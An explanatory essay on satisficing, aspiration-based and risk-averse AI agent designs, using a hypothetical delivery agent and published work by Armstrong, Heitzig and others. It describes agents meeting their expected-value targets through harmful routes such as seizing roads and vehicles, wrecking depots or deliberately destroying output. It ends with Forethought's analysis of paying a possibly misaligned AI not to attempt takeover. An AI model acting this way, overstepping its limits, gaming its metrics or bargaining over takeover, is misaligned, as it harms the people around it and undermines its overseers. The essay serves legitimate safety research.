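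Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains, he and David Gauthier think that rational people deliberate in the way that best serves their concerns, even if it sometimes requires an action that does not serve them. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire will pay someone a million dollars if at midnight they intend to drink, the next afternoon, a toxin that will make them ill for a day. The money arrives before it is time to drink, so drinking then gains them nothing. Gauthier and McClennen hold that a person who did well to adopt the plan to drink should still carry it out, which many people find impossible to believe.

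Bradley and Stefánsson say in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that most decision theorists think rationality requires sophistication rather than resolute choice. A resolute chooser violates the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. But this principle can look doubtful when fairness matters. Suppose someone has one gift for two equally deserving people, Robbie and Bobbie, and prefers to toss a coin because that gives each a chance. If Bobbie wins, Robbie no longer has a chance, so someone who cared about chances and considered only the future would keep tossing and never hand over the gift. It seems more sensible to give Bobbie the gift, since Robbie has had his chance.

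The delivery agent can't use this justification directly, because its customers gain nothing from having had a 2% chance of a delivery. The reason to honour an Idle draw is to keep the risk of Extreme at 2%, and only the designers care about that. But they can build the agent to follow its stored policy without having to persuade it that staying idle is rational, at least if it can't rewrite itself.

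Re-rolling also resembles Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. A person wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week they can earn $10,000 by permanently turning it up by one, and they can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings. If they take every offer, they end up rich but in excruciating pain. Similarly, each new draw adds at most two percentage points to the agent's chance of running Extreme, but 50 draws bring it to 64%. Michael Bratman's solution is to adopt a plan and stick to it. Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman reply that the person only needs to stop in good time, whether or not a plan fixed the stopping point. Designers could follow their advice by limiting the agent to three draws a day, which would keep the daily chance of Extreme to about 6%.

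#### When the plan is wrong

Committing to a policy stops a resolute agent from re-rolling, but the agent then keeps to bad choices as well as good ones. If it draws Idle, it does nothing all day even though it could safely deliver 20 boxes. If it has chosen the mixture of Wreck and Extreme and draws Wreck, it burns down the depot.

The loss from committing to a policy is harder to control when the agent's model is mistaken. Suppose the agent commits for a year to the careful policy, which delivers 24 boxes a day when the road is open and 8 when it is closed. The agent believes the road is closed 25% of the time, but it is actually closed 75% of the time, so the agent will deliver an average of 12 boxes a day instead of 20. After 20 days it might have seen 15 closures. If its model were right, the probability of seeing at least that many would be about four in a million.

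An agent can commit to a policy without ignoring such evidence. A policy covers every situation in the model, so if the model had allowed for different closure rates, the agent could have committed at the start to a policy of learning which rate was true. The difficulty is an event or pattern that the model never included, such as a new kind of road closure or an unexpected order from the designers to stop.

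Defenders of resoluteness allow people to reconsider their plans. Bratman wants them to keep to a plan only as long as there is no problem with it, and Lotito says that plans and actions must be consistent in the absence of new information or involuntary error. An artificial agent therefore needs a way to recognise a problem. A fall in expected utility can't be the signal, because that would bring back the repeated test and the re-rolling.

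A better signal is probably surprise, meaning evidence that was very unlikely under the agent's model. Drawing Idle had a probability of 98%, and a single closed road had a probability of 25%, so neither would justify a new choice, but fifteen closures in 20 days would. The designers would still have to decide what counts as surprising, since almost any day is improbable if described in enough detail. They would also have to decide what the agent should do next. Stopping to ask them seems safer than searching for another policy that passes, because the search would rely on the model that has just failed.

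## Does an upper limit on expected utility help?

A threshold alone can't exclude the maximizing policy, because a higher expected utility never turns a pass into a fail. Adding an upper limit changes that. The agent may now follow a policy π only if

q ≤ E[U | π] ≤ r

Here q replaces the old threshold t, and r is the new upper limit. The range from q to r is an *aspiration interval*. If the delivery agent's interval runs from 18 to 22 boxes, Plain passes with 20, Idle fails with 0 and Extreme fails with 1,000.

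Armstrong proposed this doubly bounded satisficer in *Agents that don’t become maximisers*. He partly wanted a counterexample to the common claim in AI safety that almost any agent able to modify itself will turn itself into an expected-utility maximizer.

### Armstrong's three actions

In his example, three actions give utilities of 0, 5 and 10, and the agent's expected utility has to be between 4 and 6. Before the agent acts, chance removes one of the three actions, and the agent chooses between the other two. A deterministic policy says in advance what to take from each possible pair, so there are 2³ = 8 of them. If each action is equally likely to go, they work out as follows:

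| From 0 and 5 | From 5 and 10 | From 0 and 10 | Expected utility | Between 4 and 6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.67 | No |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.33 | No |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.33 | No |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 | No |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.67 | No |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 8.33 | No |

The two policies that pass are both *intransitive*, meaning that their choices form a cycle. The first takes 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, and the second makes the opposite choice in each pair. A maximizer could choose this way only if it were indifferent among all three actions, and then it would accept all eight policies. The agent is therefore the counterexample Armstrong wanted, because no utility function describes which policies it accepts.

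Policies that use chance can pass in a less odd way. The agent could wait to see its pair, take 5 whenever it can, and toss a coin between 0 and 10 otherwise. That gives an expected utility of 5 for every pair, but only because 5 is halfway between 0 and 10. With utilities of 0, 4 and 11, the same two circular policies pass and the other six fail, but an agent left with 0 and 4 can't get above 4, which is below the range. It would do better to settle on a policy for all three pairs beforehand, so it has a reason to rewrite itself. Armstrong told a commenter that the design is highly unstable and will usually turn into something else very quickly, though not necessarily into a maximizer.

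### What the limit rules out

The limit excludes Extreme, and it also restricts how often the agent can run Extreme as part of a random mixture. Suppose no policy scores below 0. If the agent runs Extreme with probability p, its expected utility is at least 1,000p, so p can be at most 22/1,000, or 2.2%. In general, if the limit is r, the chance of a total of M or more can't exceed r/M, by Markov's inequality. If the agent discovered a policy that delivered a million boxes, it could follow that policy with a probability of at most 0.0022%. The limit therefore restricts dramatic successes more tightly as the agent becomes more capable. This is a considerable improvement on the plain satisficer, which may run Extreme every day.

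The protection weakens when scores can go far below zero. If the worst available policy scores L, the limit on the share of a policy worth M becomes

p ≤ (r − L) / (M − L)

Wreck scores −100, so an agent that can burn down the depot may run Extreme up to 122/1,100 of the time, about 11%. The earlier mixture of 89% Wreck and 11% Extreme therefore still passes. If the agent could destroy 10,000 boxes, it could run Extreme about 91% of the time and offset the excess by destroying boxes on the remaining days.

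Armstrong conceded in the post that such mixtures pass. In the discussion, a commenter worried that the agent might acquire endless intelligence and resources to raise its chance of staying in range from 99.9% to 99.999%. Armstrong replied that it wouldn't need to, because the test applies to expected utility. If the range is 0.8 to 1, a 90% chance of scoring 1 and a 10% chance of scoring 0 gives an expected utility of 0.9, which already passes. Doubts about its sensors or calculations might reduce the 90% to 89%, which still passes. But he agreed that nothing would stop the agent from acquiring the resources anyway and then adding some deliberate inefficiency, and wrote that in this respect "it isn't really any better" than a satisficer.

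A plan can be inefficient without involving chance. The delivery agent could seize every vehicle in the city, use them to deliver 20 boxes and leave the other 980 in the depot. This plan has the same score as Plain, so any upper limit on the score that allows Plain also allows this plan.

### Limiting each outcome

Another option is to penalize overshooting in each run rather than on average. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, consider a utility function that falls once the agent has received enough reward:

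u = −|ω − total reward|

where ω is the desired amount. They have in mind, for example, an agent that gathers a resource it shares with others and shouldn't take more than it needs. They also distinguish between applying such a function to the average reward and applying it to each run and then averaging. For the delivery agent with ω = 20, the difference is large:

| Policy | Applied to the average | Applied to each run |
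|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Idle | −20 | −20 |
| Extreme | −980 | −980 |
| 2% Extreme, 98% Idle | 0 | −39.2 |
| 11% Extreme, 89% Wreck | −1 | −214.6 |

Applied to each run, the penalty makes both mixtures worse than doing nothing. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested this approach, applying the range to utility before averaging. Armstrong objected that an agent that maximizes the resulting quantity is a maximizer again. Like the pink-car robot, it would use up resources to become ever surer of its target. The commenter reasonably replied that the world in which the agent is surest of delivering 20 boxes is probably much less strange than the world in which it delivers as many as possible.

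A penalty of this shape can also require more computation. Vamplew and colleagues point out that it doesn't add up step by step, so a learning agent may have to keep a record of its past rewards as well as the current state. Expected totals do add up step by step, and the most developed version of the upper limit uses this property.

### Hitting a target step by step

Jobst Heitzig leads SatisfIA, a research project that designs agents whose goals are ranges, or "aspirations", instead of quantities to maximize. His *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (2024), a series of posts he wrote partly with Dima and Fischer, starts with the simplest case, in which the range is a single number E and the agent has to make its expected total exactly E. The total might be a number of boxes or a temperature, and the designers don't assume that more is better.

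Before acting, the agent uses its model of the world to compute the lowest and highest expected total it could still obtain from every state s. Call these V_low(s) and V_high(s). It also computes Q_low(s, a) and Q_high(s, a), the lowest and highest expected totals if it takes action a in state s. It works backwards from the end of the task:

Q_high(s, a) = average over next states s′ of [amount gained + V_high(s′)]

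V_high(s) = largest Q_high(s, a) among the available actions

The lower values come from the same equations with "smallest" in place of "largest". Then, in each state, the agent does the following:

1. It gives every action its own target. This is E if E lies between the action's Q_low and Q_high, and otherwise whichever of the two is nearer.
2. It picks an action a⁻ whose target E⁻ is at most E, and an action a⁺ whose target E⁺ is at least E.
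3. It takes a⁺ with probability p = (E − E⁻) / (E⁺ − E⁻), and otherwise takes a⁻. If both targets equal E, any probability will do.
4. It works out where the chosen action's target lies in that action's range, as a fraction λ of the way from Q_low to Q_high.
5. It observes the next state s′ and sets its new target at the same relative position, V_low(s′) + λ · [V_high(s′) − V_low(s′)].

Heitzig and his coauthors illustrate this with a robot that shops for apples and has a target of 2.5. It can stay at home, walk to the market and be sure of arriving in time, or take a bus that arrives before closing time with probability 2/3. At the market it can buy three or six apples. The expected number of apples ranges from 3 to 6 if it walks and from 2 to 4 if it takes the bus, and is 0 if it stays at home.

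If the robot considers staying and walking, their targets are 0 and 3, so it walks with probability 2.5/3 = 5/6 and then buys three apples. If it considers staying and taking the bus, it takes the bus for certain, because 2.5 is within the bus's range of 2 to 4. The target is a quarter of the way up that range, so if the robot reaches the market, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. It meets this target by buying six apples with probability 1/4 and three otherwise. If it misses the market, its target becomes 0. The expected total is ⅔ × 3.75 = 2.5, as required.

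Heitzig and colleagues prove that the expected total equals the target exactly if the model predicts the effects of actions correctly and the initial target lies between the lowest and highest reachable expected totals. The probability in step 3 makes the two actions' targets average E. The rescaling in step 5 is linear, so the gains plus the new targets average the chosen action's target. Applying both facts backwards from the last step gives the result. The guarantee would not apply if the model overestimated the bus's chance of arriving in time. If that chance were really only 1/3, the robot would average 1.25 apples instead of 2.5.

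An agent of this kind also has less reason to re-roll. When the robot misses the market, or the delivery agent draws Idle, the target falls to 0 and the agent accepts the result. An agent that checks a fixed threshold after every event would try again.

#### Ice ages and greenhouses

The guarantee covers only the average, which an agent can meet in terrible ways. The simplest proof that a target is reachable uses one of them. The agent chooses at random between the maximizing and minimizing policies, with probabilities that make the average equal the target, and follows the chosen policy throughout. Heitzig and his coauthors warn that an agent tasked with restoring the Earth's pre-industrial climate, measured by average temperature, could randomize between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. If the ice age would leave the planet 10 degrees too cold and the greenhouse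 effect 30 degrees too hot, a 25% chance of the greenhouse effect would make the expected error zero.

They also considered tossing a coin at every step to choose between the most extreme actions in each direction. The total over many steps might be moderate, but every action would be extreme, and it's unclear how to compute the right odds for the coin.

Their algorithm avoids this when some action has a range that contains the target. Suppose the delivery agent has a target of 20 and picks a⁻ at random from Idle and Plain, and a⁺ at random from Plain and Extreme. If either pick is Plain, the agent always follows Plain. It picks Idle and Extreme a quarter of the time, and then runs Extreme with probability 2%, so its overall chance of running Extreme is 0.5%. Listing Extreme as nine separate routes raised the randomly choosing satisficer's chance of running it from 50% to 90%, but would raise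 this agent's chance only to 0.9%.

When the target is outside an action's range, step 1 moves that action's target to the nearest end of the range. Heitzig and his coauthors acknowledge that an agent that takes such an action will behave exactly like a maximizer or a minimizer from then on. They considered a gentler rule that sets each action's target at the same relative position in the action's range as E has in the state's range. But they show with a very small example that this rule makes the total vary unnecessarily.

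Suppose an agent can buy zero or one apple on each of two days, and its target is one apple in total, the middle of the possible range of 0 to 2. If it buys nothing on the first day, it can end up with 0 to 1 apples, so the gentler rule sets its new target at 0.5. If it buys one, it can end up with 1 to 2, and the new target is 1.5. The agent tosses a coin between the two actions so that these targets average to 1. Either way, it needs an average of 0.5 more apples on the second day, so it tosses another coin. It ends up with 0, 1 or 2 apples with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, although it could have guaranteed exactly one. Under step 1 as it stands, both first-day actions get a target of 1, and the agent buys one apple on one of the two days.

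The rescaling in step 5 can cause trouble too. Suppose the agent sets out on the careful policy, which delivers 24 boxes if the main road is open and 8 if it is closed, before it knows whether the road is open. If Idle and Extreme remain possible either way, the range is 0 to 1,000 in both cases, so a target of 20 stays at 20 after the agent learns that the road is closed. The agent then has to run Extreme with a probability of at least 1.2%, just as it would under the repeated test.

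Heitzig and his coauthors mention the remedy of measuring the ranges between two moderate reference policies instead of the minimizing and maximizing ones. If the delivery agent uses Idle and the careful policy, the range is 0 to 24 on an open road, 0 to 8 on a closed one, and 0 to 20 before the agent knows which it is. A target of 20 is at the top of that last range, so it becomes 24 if the agent sees that the road is open and 8 if it sees that the road is closed. On a closed road, the agent can deliver 8 boxes and stop. But the designers have to supply a policy they trust, and they can't identify one from the upper limit alone.

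### From a target to an interval

Heitzig soon replaced exact targets with aspiration intervals. He reasoned that a policy must be very precise to make an expected total exactly equal some number, and that such policies are unusual and therefore potentially dangerous. A little leeway makes almost no difference to most tasks and gives the agent more freedom to use separate safety criteria when choosing which two actions to mix.

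The household in the shopping example eats about 21 apples a week and wants five in reserve. If it has x apples left, it could ask the robot for 26 − x apples, give or take two. Controlling the average makes sense here, because the errors even out over the weeks if the apples don't spoil and no single trip goes very wrong.

All the mixtures of Idle, Plain and Extreme can be drawn as a triangle. Those worth exactly 20 boxes lie on a line, which has no area. Those worth between 18 and 22 form a strip that covers about 0.8% of the triangle, and no mixture in the strip is more than 2.2% Extreme. A threshold of 20 with no upper limit would accept 98% of the triangle.

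The algorithm barely changes when the target becomes an interval. Each action gets its own interval, as close as possible to the current one but within the action's own range and no wider than the current one. The agent uses the midpoints to choose its actions and their probabilities. Because none of the intervals is wider than the current one, the resulting mixture stays inside it, and Heitzig proves that the expected total then falls in the original interval. The proof again assumes that the model is correct and the interval is achievable.

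An upper limit helps only if it is below the highest total the agent can reach. Otherwise, the rule is the same as satisficing. If the highest reachable total is 1,000, an interval from 20 to 1,000 allows exactly the same options as a threshold of 20, including Extreme.

Even so, Dima and colleagues show that an agent that starts as a satisficer may stop being one partway through. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to state A, where the agent can expect between 0 and 10, or to state B, where it can expect between 0 and 30. The action's range is 0 to 20. If the agent's interval is 12 to 20, maximizing is allowed. The interval's midpoint, 16, is 80% of the way up the action's range, and the same position is 8 in A and 24 in B. The algorithm centres a copy of the interval on each of these points and shrinks it if it doesn't fit within the state's range. In A the interval becomes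 6 to 10, but in B it becomes 20 to 28, so the agent may no longer aim for 30. This side effect is welcome, but it depends on how the ranges happen to differ, and in A the agent may still maximize.

### More than one quantity

The ice-age problem arises because an interval restricts only one quantity, and two disasters can cancel out in it. *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook* (2024) sketched an extension to several quantities, and Dima and colleagues worked it out later that year. The user specifies a set of acceptable combinations of expected totals. For example, a shopper might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €10.

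The set has to be *convex*, which means that any mixture of acceptable combinations is also acceptable. Unlike an interval, a set with gaps doesn't have this property. *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* notes that if an agent may aim for any set of expected utilities, a mix of acceptable policies can be unacceptable. If 18 to 22 boxes and 38 to 42 boxes were acceptable but nothing in between was, an agent that tossed a coin to choose between 20 and 40 boxes would average 30, which is unacceptable.

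With several quantities, the lowest and highest totals no longer describe what the agent can reach. Dima and colleagues instead use reference policies, one more than the number of quantities. With two quantities, the expected totals of three policies form the corners of a triangle, and the agent can reach any point inside it by mixing the policies. At each step the agent picks one action freely, picks others that move the expected totals towards each corner, and gives the free choice as much probability as the goal allows. The guarantee still holds if the model is correct and the acceptable set overlaps the triangle.

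The method needs fairly little computation. Preparation takes time proportional to the number of transitions between states, and the work at each step grows polynomially with the number of quantities. Dima and colleagues couldn't prove how long it takes to find suitable reference policies, but simulations in small random environments suggest that the number of attempts needed grows in proportion to the number of quantities. Preliminary experiments with a single quantity also suggest that an agent could learn its reference policies by trial and error instead of computing them from a complete model. These results concern whether the agent can meet its goal and don't measure how much harm it does along the way.

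Adding a condition on a second quantity can exclude a bad mixture if both outcomes in it do badly on that quantity. SatisfIA suggests asking a climate-managing system to keep warming between zero and two degrees without decreasing global GDP. An ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect may average out to an acceptable temperature, but both would ruin the economy, so mixing them would fail the GDP condition.

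The most useful quantities may be those that equal 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected value of such a quantity is the event's probability, so the user can set a maximum probability for an undesirable event. The delivery agent's designers could ask for 18 to 22 expected boxes and at most a 0.1% chance of seizing anyone's vehicle. The mixture of 2% Extreme and 98% Idle would then fail. Good behaviour on other days couldn't compensate for a seizure, because the quantity is never negative, much like the costs in RePO after Peng and colleagues removed the negative ones. The agent could still run Extreme once every 1,000 days on average. It could also drive its own van through the crowds any number of times, unless the designers also limited that.

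## Do limits on variance and other measures of risk help?

An aspiration interval controls the average number of boxes but puts no direct limit on how widely the results vary around it. The obvious addition is a *variance cap*, a largest permitted variance v. The agent may then follow a policy π only if

E[U | π] ≥ t and Var(U | π) ≤ v

Finance has used similar reasoning since the 1950s, when Harry Markowitz proposed judging investments by the mean and variance of their returns.

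Consider again the gamble that pays M boxes with probability t/M and otherwise nothing. Its variance is t(M − t), so it passes only if

M ≤ t + v/t

With t = 20 and v = 100 (a standard deviation of 10 boxes), the prize can be at most 25 boxes and the agent must win it at least 80% of the time. The cap excludes the mixture of 2% Extreme and 98% Idle, which has a variance of 19,600. It also excludes the mixture of 89% Wreck and 11% Extreme, which passed an interval from 18 to 22 but has a variance of about 118,000.

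Extreme still satisfies the variance cap, because it delivers 1,000 boxes every time and so has no variance. If the agent runs Extreme with probability p and Plain otherwise, the variance is p(1 − p) · 980², which stays within the cap only if p is below about 1 in 9,600 or above about 9,599 in 9,600. The cap therefore has the strange effect of forbidding a 50% chance of grave harm while allowing harm that is almost certain.

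Combining the variance cap with the upper limit on the average solves this problem. With an interval from 18 to 22 and a variance cap of 100, Cantelli's inequality implies that no policy can have more than about a 0.01% chance of delivering 1,000 or more boxes. The interval alone allowed a 2.2% chance, or 11% once the agent could burn down a depot.

Neither limit takes uncounted harm into account. If the agent seizes the city's roads, clears them of other traffic and delivers exactly 20 boxes, the average is 20 and the variance is 0, just as for Plain. A strict cap on variance can even favour this kind of control. The careful policy, which delivers 24 or 8 boxes depending on the road, has a variance of 48. Lowering the cap to 40 would rule out that policy but still allow the agent to seize the roads. Other people make ordinary work somewhat unpredictable, and an agent can make its results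 more predictable by controlling those people.

### Borch's lotteries

A variance cap also penalizes policies for good surprises. Suppose the agent delivers 20 boxes, with a 1% chance of a harmless bulk order that brings the total to 2,020. This policy never does worse than Plain, but its variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 2,000² = 39,600, so it fails the cap. If the bulk order were certain, the variance would be 0 and the policy would pass, so the designers' distrust of high scores would not justify rejecting the uncertain version.

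Karl Borch, a Norwegian insurance theorist, thought that cases of this type discredited the whole approach. Borch (1969), in *A Note on Uncertainty and Indifference Curves*, attacked the idea that an investor could be indifferent between two investments on the basis of their means and variances alone. Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility*, illustrate his argument with two lottery tickets:

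- Ticket A pays 25 or loses 5, with equal probability. Its mean is 10 and its variance is 225.
- Ticket B pays 45 or loses 5, with equal probability. Its mean is 20 and its variance is 625.

B is plainly better than A, since it has the same chance of winning, the same loss and a larger prize. This counts against being indifferent between any two investments with these means and variances on the grounds that the higher mean makes up for the higher variance.

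Borch showed how to build such a pair for any two investments that differ in both mean and standard deviation. Write μ₁ and μ₂ for the means and σ₁ and σ₂ for the standard deviations. Both gambles pay the same amount x with probability 1 − p, and otherwise pay y₁ or y₂, where

x = (σ₁μ₂ − σ₂μ₁) / (σ₁ − σ₂)

p = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / [(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²]

y₁ = μ₁ + σ₁(σ₁ − σ₂) / (μ₁ − μ₂), and y₂ = μ₂ + σ₂(σ₁ − σ₂) / (μ₁ − μ₂)

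The gambles differ only in y₁ and y₂, so nobody who prefers more to less can be indifferent between them. A satisficer with a variance cap doesn't have to be indifferent between any gambles, but whenever the cap accepts one combination of mean and variance and rejects another with a higher mean, the formulas give a rejected gamble that is better than an accepted one. The bulk order is an example, with μ₁ = 20, σ₁ = 0, μ₂ = 40 and σ₂² = 39,600.

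Johnstone and Lindley think Borch went too far in concluding that mean-variance indifference curves can't exist, and they describe a reply that David Baron published in 1977. Someone who cares only about mean and variance has, in effect, a quadratic utility function, 2ax − x², which rises until x reaches a and then falls. At least one payoff in each of Borch's pairs must be greater than a, so his counterexamples can't arise if no available investment can pay more than a.

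The falling part is absurd for money, because nobody is worse off for having another dollar they could give away, but it may be what the designers want for an agent with an untrustworthy score. The expected value of 2aU − U² equals a² − E[(U − a)²], so this function penalizes the squared distance from a fixed target a instead of from the policy's own average. If the designers replaced the variance cap with the condition E[(U − 20)²] ≤ 100, Extreme would fail, with a squared distance of 960,400. The bulk order would now fail whether its chance was 1% or 100%. The agent that seizes the roads to deliver exactly 20 boxes would still pass.

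### Planning over many steps

A variance cap is also hard to apply to an agent that acts many times. A satisficer with such a cap needs a policy with a mean of at least λ and a variance of at most v. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that deciding whether any such policy exists is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for every case would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found one.

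The proof uses a small world in which the agent's task ends immediately half the time, with a total of 0. Otherwise the agent passes through n stages, and at stage i it must either gain or lose rᵢ. A variance of zero requires the total to be 0 in every case, so the agent has to divide the numbers r₁ to rₙ into two groups with equal sums. Each extra stage doubles the number of possible divisions, and no known method is fast for all sets of numbers.

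The difficulty depends on the size of the numbers. Mannor and Tsitsiklis also give algorithms that can be practical when the rewards are modest whole numbers and the agent keeps track of its running total. Finding a policy that ignores the running total is even harder. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still described the lack of an efficient approach to mean-variance choice over a limited number of steps as a gap in the field. The condition on squared distance from a fixed target is easier, because it is an ordinary expected value once the agent remembers its running total.

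Even an agent with unlimited computing power might behave oddly under a variance cap. Mannor and Tsitsiklis point out that after unexpectedly large early gains, an agent may deliberately seek losses to keep the variance small. Suppose the delivery agent delivers 20 boxes on half its days and 44 on the other half. The variance is 144, which exceeds the cap of 100. If the agent throws four boxes into the river on every good day, it delivers 20 or 40 boxes a day and the variance falls to 100, which the cap allows.

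### Fourteen apples

The variance of a total depends on everything the agent will do later, so a simpler score would make each action easier to judge. Heitzig and his coauthors tried this with their aspiration algorithm, which lets the agent choose the two actions it mixes. They considered keeping both actions' targets close to the agent's current target, because widely separated targets add variance. They also tested two simple scores meant to steer the agent away from extreme behaviour.

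In the test, an agent has a week to bring home fourteen apples. Each day it can harvest up to six, or eat up to six of those it has. Harvesting two a day would be enough.

One score penalizes extreme *targets* by measuring how far an action's target is from the middle of the range of totals still possible after the action. On the first day, harvesting *a* apples leaves the agent able to finish the week with anything from *a* − 36 to *a* + 36, and the middle of that range is *a*. The target is 14, so the best permitted value of *a* is 6. The next day the agent needs eight more apples and again harvests six. On the third day it harvests the last two and then rests.

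The other score penalizes extreme *actions*, meaning harvests far from zero. Doing nothing has the lowest penalty, so the agent does nothing for the first four days, while it can still reach fourteen later. On the fifth day it has to start harvesting, because the last two days can bring in only twelve. It harvests two apples that day, then six on each of the last two days.

| What the agent minimizes each day | Apples harvested |
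|---|---|
| Extremity of the target | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Extremity of the action | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |
| The sum of the two | 6, 4, 2, 1, then one more on a later day |

Both scores fail because they are calculated only one step ahead. The score for extreme targets penalizes unfinished work, so the agent works as hard as possible until the work is done. The score for extreme actions penalizes today's work but leaves out the work that today's rest will force on the agent later. Adding the scores spreads the work a little better, but the agent still begins with the largest harvest possible. If it minimized the sum of squared harvests over the whole week, it would pick two apples every day, for a sum of 28, compared with 76 for each of the plans in the first two rows of the table.

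A score that accounts for later effects solves the apple problem, and Heitzig and his coauthors propose some. One measures how much disorder the agent could cause in the future course of events, and another measures how much the world will differ at the end from how it was at the start. But they advise against strictly minimizing any such score or combination of scores, because the designers will probably have forgotten some aspect of safety. An agent that minimizes an incomplete safety score has the same problem as one that maximizes an incomplete utility function.

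Their alternative is to use the scores loosely. The agent might discard the actions that do badly on one score, discard more based on another, and then choose at random among the rest, with better-scoring actions somewhat more likely. If S(a) is the score of action a, and lower is safer, the probability of choosing a could be proportional to e^(−βS(a)), where a small β keeps the choice fairly random. This avoids pushing any one score to its extreme, but as with other random choices, the result depends on how the designers list the actions.

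### Limits on bad outcomes

Variance treats results above and below the average alike. Designers who mainly worry about bad results could restrict only those, in one of two common ways:

- A *probability limit* requires P(U < k) ≤ α. The chance of falling short of k must be at most α.
- A limit on *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) requires the average utility over the worst share α of outcomes to be at least c.

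*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), a paper on agents that learn by trial and error, defines CVaR for costs, so the worst outcomes are those with the highest costs and the limit on CVaR is a maximum.

Suppose the delivery agent's probability limit allows at most a 5% chance of delivering fewer than 20 boxes, and its CVaR limit requires an average of at least 15 boxes over the worst 5% of outcomes. Every policy in this table has an expected utility of at least 20.

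| Policy | Variance (at most 100) | Chance of fewer than 20 (at most 5%) | Average of worst 5% (at least 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0% | 20 |
| Careful policy | 48 | 25%, fails | 8, fails |
| 25 boxes, with a 4% chance of 15 | 3.84 | 4% | 17 |
| 25 boxes, with a 4% chance of −100 | 600, fails | 4% | −75, fails |
| 2% Extreme, 98% Idle | 19,600, fails | 98%, fails | 0, fails |
| 2% Extreme, 98% Plain | about 18,800, fails | 0% | 20 |
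| 20 boxes, with a 1% chance of 2,020 | 39,600, fails | 0% | 20 |
| Seize the roads, deliver exactly 20 | 0 | 0% | 20 |
| Extreme | 0 | 0% | 1,000 |

The probability limit and the CVaR limit both allow the bulk order, which is sensible, since it never delivers fewer than 20 boxes. For the same reason, they allow any mixture of Extreme and Plain.

A probability limit depends on how often the agent falls short, not by how much. As the two policies that usually deliver 25 boxes show, delivering 15 boxes therefore counts the same as burning down a depot. Once a day is certain to fall short, the agent can do any further damage that the average allows. If it delivered 1,000 boxes on 96% of days, it could destroy 23,500 on each remaining day and still have an average of 20.

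CVaR takes the size of the shortfall into account. For the policy with a 4% chance of −100, the worst 5% of outcomes are that 4% and another 1% at 25 boxes, and their average is −75. But because CVaR is an average, good results within the worst 5% can make up for terrible ones. For example, if the agent followed Wreck 1% of the time and Extreme the other 99%, four fifths of the worst 5% would be days with 1,000 boxes. The average would be 780, so the policy would pass easily.

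Reducing α helps with rare disasters. When α is 100%, the CVaR limit is the plain expected-utility test, and as α approaches zero, the limit approaches Simon's rule that every possible outcome must be satisfactory. But a small α makes the limit harder to check. If the designers simulate 1,000 days, only 50 of them determine the average of the worst 5%, and one determines the average of the worst 0.1%.

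### Building caution into the utility function

Instead of restricting how U varies, the designers could change U so that additional boxes count for less. The simplest version is to cap it. With a cap of 20, the mixture of 2% Extreme and 98% Idle was worth only 0.4. A smoother version makes utility level off gradually:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the number of boxes, and α, which is no longer a probability, sets how quickly utility levels off. A function of this form has *constant absolute risk aversion* (CARA). With α = 0.1, Idle has a utility of 0, Plain about 0.865, Extreme almost exactly 1, and Wreck about −22,000.

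If the agent is a satisficer and its threshold is Plain's 0.865, the new function removes most of its freedom to gamble. Idle can make up at most 13.5% of a mixture with Extreme, down from 98%, and Wreck's largest share falls from 89% to about 1 in 163,000. Under the plain box count, the agent's slack grew as it became more capable, but u never exceeds 1, so finding a safe way to deliver a million boxes adds almost nothing to that slack. The bulk order passes because u always rises with the number of boxes, so an extra box never lowers a policy's score. The new function seems a better repair than a variance cap for damage that the designers remembered to count.

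Extreme also passes, and a maximizer with this utility function would still prefer it to Plain. A hard cap at 20 makes the two equal, but a maximizer would then behave like the pink-car robot.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes risk-averse utility for a different purpose, which is to make it possible for developers to pay an AI to cooperate if its goals have turned out wrong and it might try to seize power. The paper proposes training AI systems so that money, computing power and other resources have diminishing value for them, and recommends the CARA function as an ideal to approximate. Such a system would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing.

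The amounts can be surprisingly small. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and gets nothing if it fails. If it values resources in direct proportion to their quantity, its developers would have to offer it more than half the universe. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 per dollar values any huge fortune at almost exactly 1, so it values the attempt at about 0.5. If it believes there is a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay it x dollars, it prefers cooperation when

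0.51 · (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which requires a payment of about $394. Forethought calculates that this is equivalent to about 10 cents a day at a discount rate of 10% a year. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the price would rise to roughly $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which might still be affordable for a very capable system.

Because large sums are almost equally valuable to such an agent, it mainly compares probabilities. This makes it cheap to bribe, but Forethought acknowledges that an AI nearly certain of succeeding will attempt a takeover anyway, because no promise of payment is as reliable. Forethought replies that earlier systems, or the same system earlier in training, would probably be less confident and could help with safety research in the meantime.

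An AI can also be too risk-averse. Suppose it can either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. If its risk aversion, α, is 0.01, it will cooperate. If α is above about 0.072, it will steal, because it values $10 more than half as much as any larger sum. The delivery agent could likewise seize the roads if that made delivering 20 boxes slightly more certain than honest driving did.

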